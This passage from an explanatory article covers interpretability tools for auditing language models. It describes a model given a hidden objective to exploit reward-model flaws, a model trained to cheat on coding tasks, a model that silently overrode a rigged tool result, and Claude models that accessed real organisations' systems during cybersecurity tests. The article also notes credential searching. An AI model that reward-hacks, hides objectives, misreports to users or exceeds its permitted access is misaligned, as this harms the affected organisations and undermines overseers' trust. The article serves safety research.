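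Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two more carefully. They trained an autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text, without the invented documents. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of natural language autoencoders | Effect of sparse autoencoders |
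|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable help |
| Only the early data, which included the invented documents | No benefit, because a simple search was enough | No reliable help |
| All of it | More agents found the cause | No reliable help |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and then read descriptions of the model's activations that referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a cause that conversation alone does not. The method was less useful for finding the model's odd habits, since agents that used it did not notice significantly more of them.

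The experiment also gave the new method some advantages. The team trained it at a layer where earlier research had found the relevant feature. A version trained at a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

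Researchers using the Jacobian lens found traces of the same objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the objective. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have had to notice them among many unremarkable ones, such as "assistant" and "bot".

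Such words are also not a safe measure of bad intentions. In another test, Anthropic taught a model to cheat on coding tasks, first by training it on documents about cheating and then by rewarding it on the tasks. Words such as "fraud" and "secretly" became more frequent during the second stage, but they had already appeared in the lens after the first, so at least some of them may simply have reflected what the model had read.

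### English questions and Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Nobody had planted this fault, and its cause was not visible in the outputs.

In one case, descriptions of the activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language the model would later use and rarely to other foreign languages.

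The team suspected that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" language. This could happen if some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The researchers checked the training data and found such examples. Correcting or removing them is the obvious remedy, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report whether doing so stopped the switching.

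The researchers could have found the same examples without looking at activations, by searching for English prompts with non-English answers. The descriptions helped by giving them a reason to run that search.

Internal evidence can also change how serious a fault looks. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. From the transcript alone, this might look like a decision to deceive the user. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and reused it, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the model attended to both numbers but more strongly to its own.

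In a similar test, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. The prompt included a statement that tool calls were private, which may explain the word, so auditors need to check such words against the prompt before treating them as evidence of a plan.

### A remedy based on the lens

The Jacobian lens also led to a new way of changing a model's behaviour. If a model reasons partly with words it might say later, training it to say different things when asked to reflect might also change how it behaves when it isn't asked to.

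The researchers collected 10,000 partly finished tasks, added a request to pause and reflect, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reflections based on Anthropic's principles for Claude. They then fine-tuned the model to produce these reflections without seeing the principles. They did not train it on better ways of doing the tasks.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had invented a software bug. In the other, they instructed the model to mislead users. Scores range from 0 (full honesty) to 1 (open deception).

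| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related word vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Instructions to mislead | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the vectors cancelled most of the improvement but had no effect on the original model, which is strong evidence that the training worked in the way the researchers predicted. The result on the second test is less clear, because removing the vectors also made the original model less honest, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48. A developer choosing a training method would still need to compare this one with ordinary training on honest answers.

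### When test models broke into real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had accessed the systems of real organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. It had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three such incidents, involving six runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models were doing exercises in which they had to find information hidden on another computer. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the count had risen to four incidents and seven runs by September.

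Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. This leaves open what the models believed, which affects the remedy. If a model thought its target was simulated, the most urgent fix is to isolate the test environment properly. If it recognised a real organisation and carried on, the model itself also needs to change.

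Recognising a test made Sonnet 4.5 behave better, but in this case, believing they were in a simulation may have made the models less careful. A transcript may not show whether it did, since models don't write down everything that influences them.

For its September assessment, Anthropic combined an analysis of activations with two methods that don't look inside the model. It tested the models outside the original context and resampled the transcripts, which means running a model again from the same point to see what else it might do. If a model continues its attack in 90 of 100 new runs, the original attack was not a rare outcome. Resampling can't show whether the model believed the target was real, but analysing the activations might. Without a confirmed example from the same setting of a model believing the target was real, or believing it was not, even a clear result from the activations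 would need support from the other two methods.

Anthropic discovered the incidents by reviewing past runs, without using activations. Earlier tests had also revealed related behaviour. noze reports that Anthropic had already documented Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials and Claude Fable 5 making excuses for fixing prices. Anthropic has asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

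### Amodei's aim for 2027

These cases are far from showing that activations can reliably detect most problems. People noticed the Russian answers, the rigged tool and the break-ins first, then used activations to look for the causes. The clearest exception is test awareness, which activations revealed in evaluations where the model's output never mentioned it.

To say that a method detects "most" problems, researchers also need to know how many there are. They know this only for models in which they planted the problems themselves, and so far they have tested the new methods on very few of those. Even a perfect result on a small set would prove little, because a method that detects 74% of planted problems would still find ten out of ten about one time in twenty. Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones, because researchers often plant them by training the model on text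 that describes them.

Reliable detection would also require few false alarms, and natural language autoencoders still produce false claims at a substantial rate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that the Jacobian lens is enough to monitor a model, because a well-practised behaviour could run without using the representations the lens reads.

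Amodei's aim was to detect faults, which may not require reverse engineering a whole model. To test this directly, researchers would give auditors many models, some with different kinds of planted fault and some with none, and count both the faults the auditors miss and the faults they report in models that have none.
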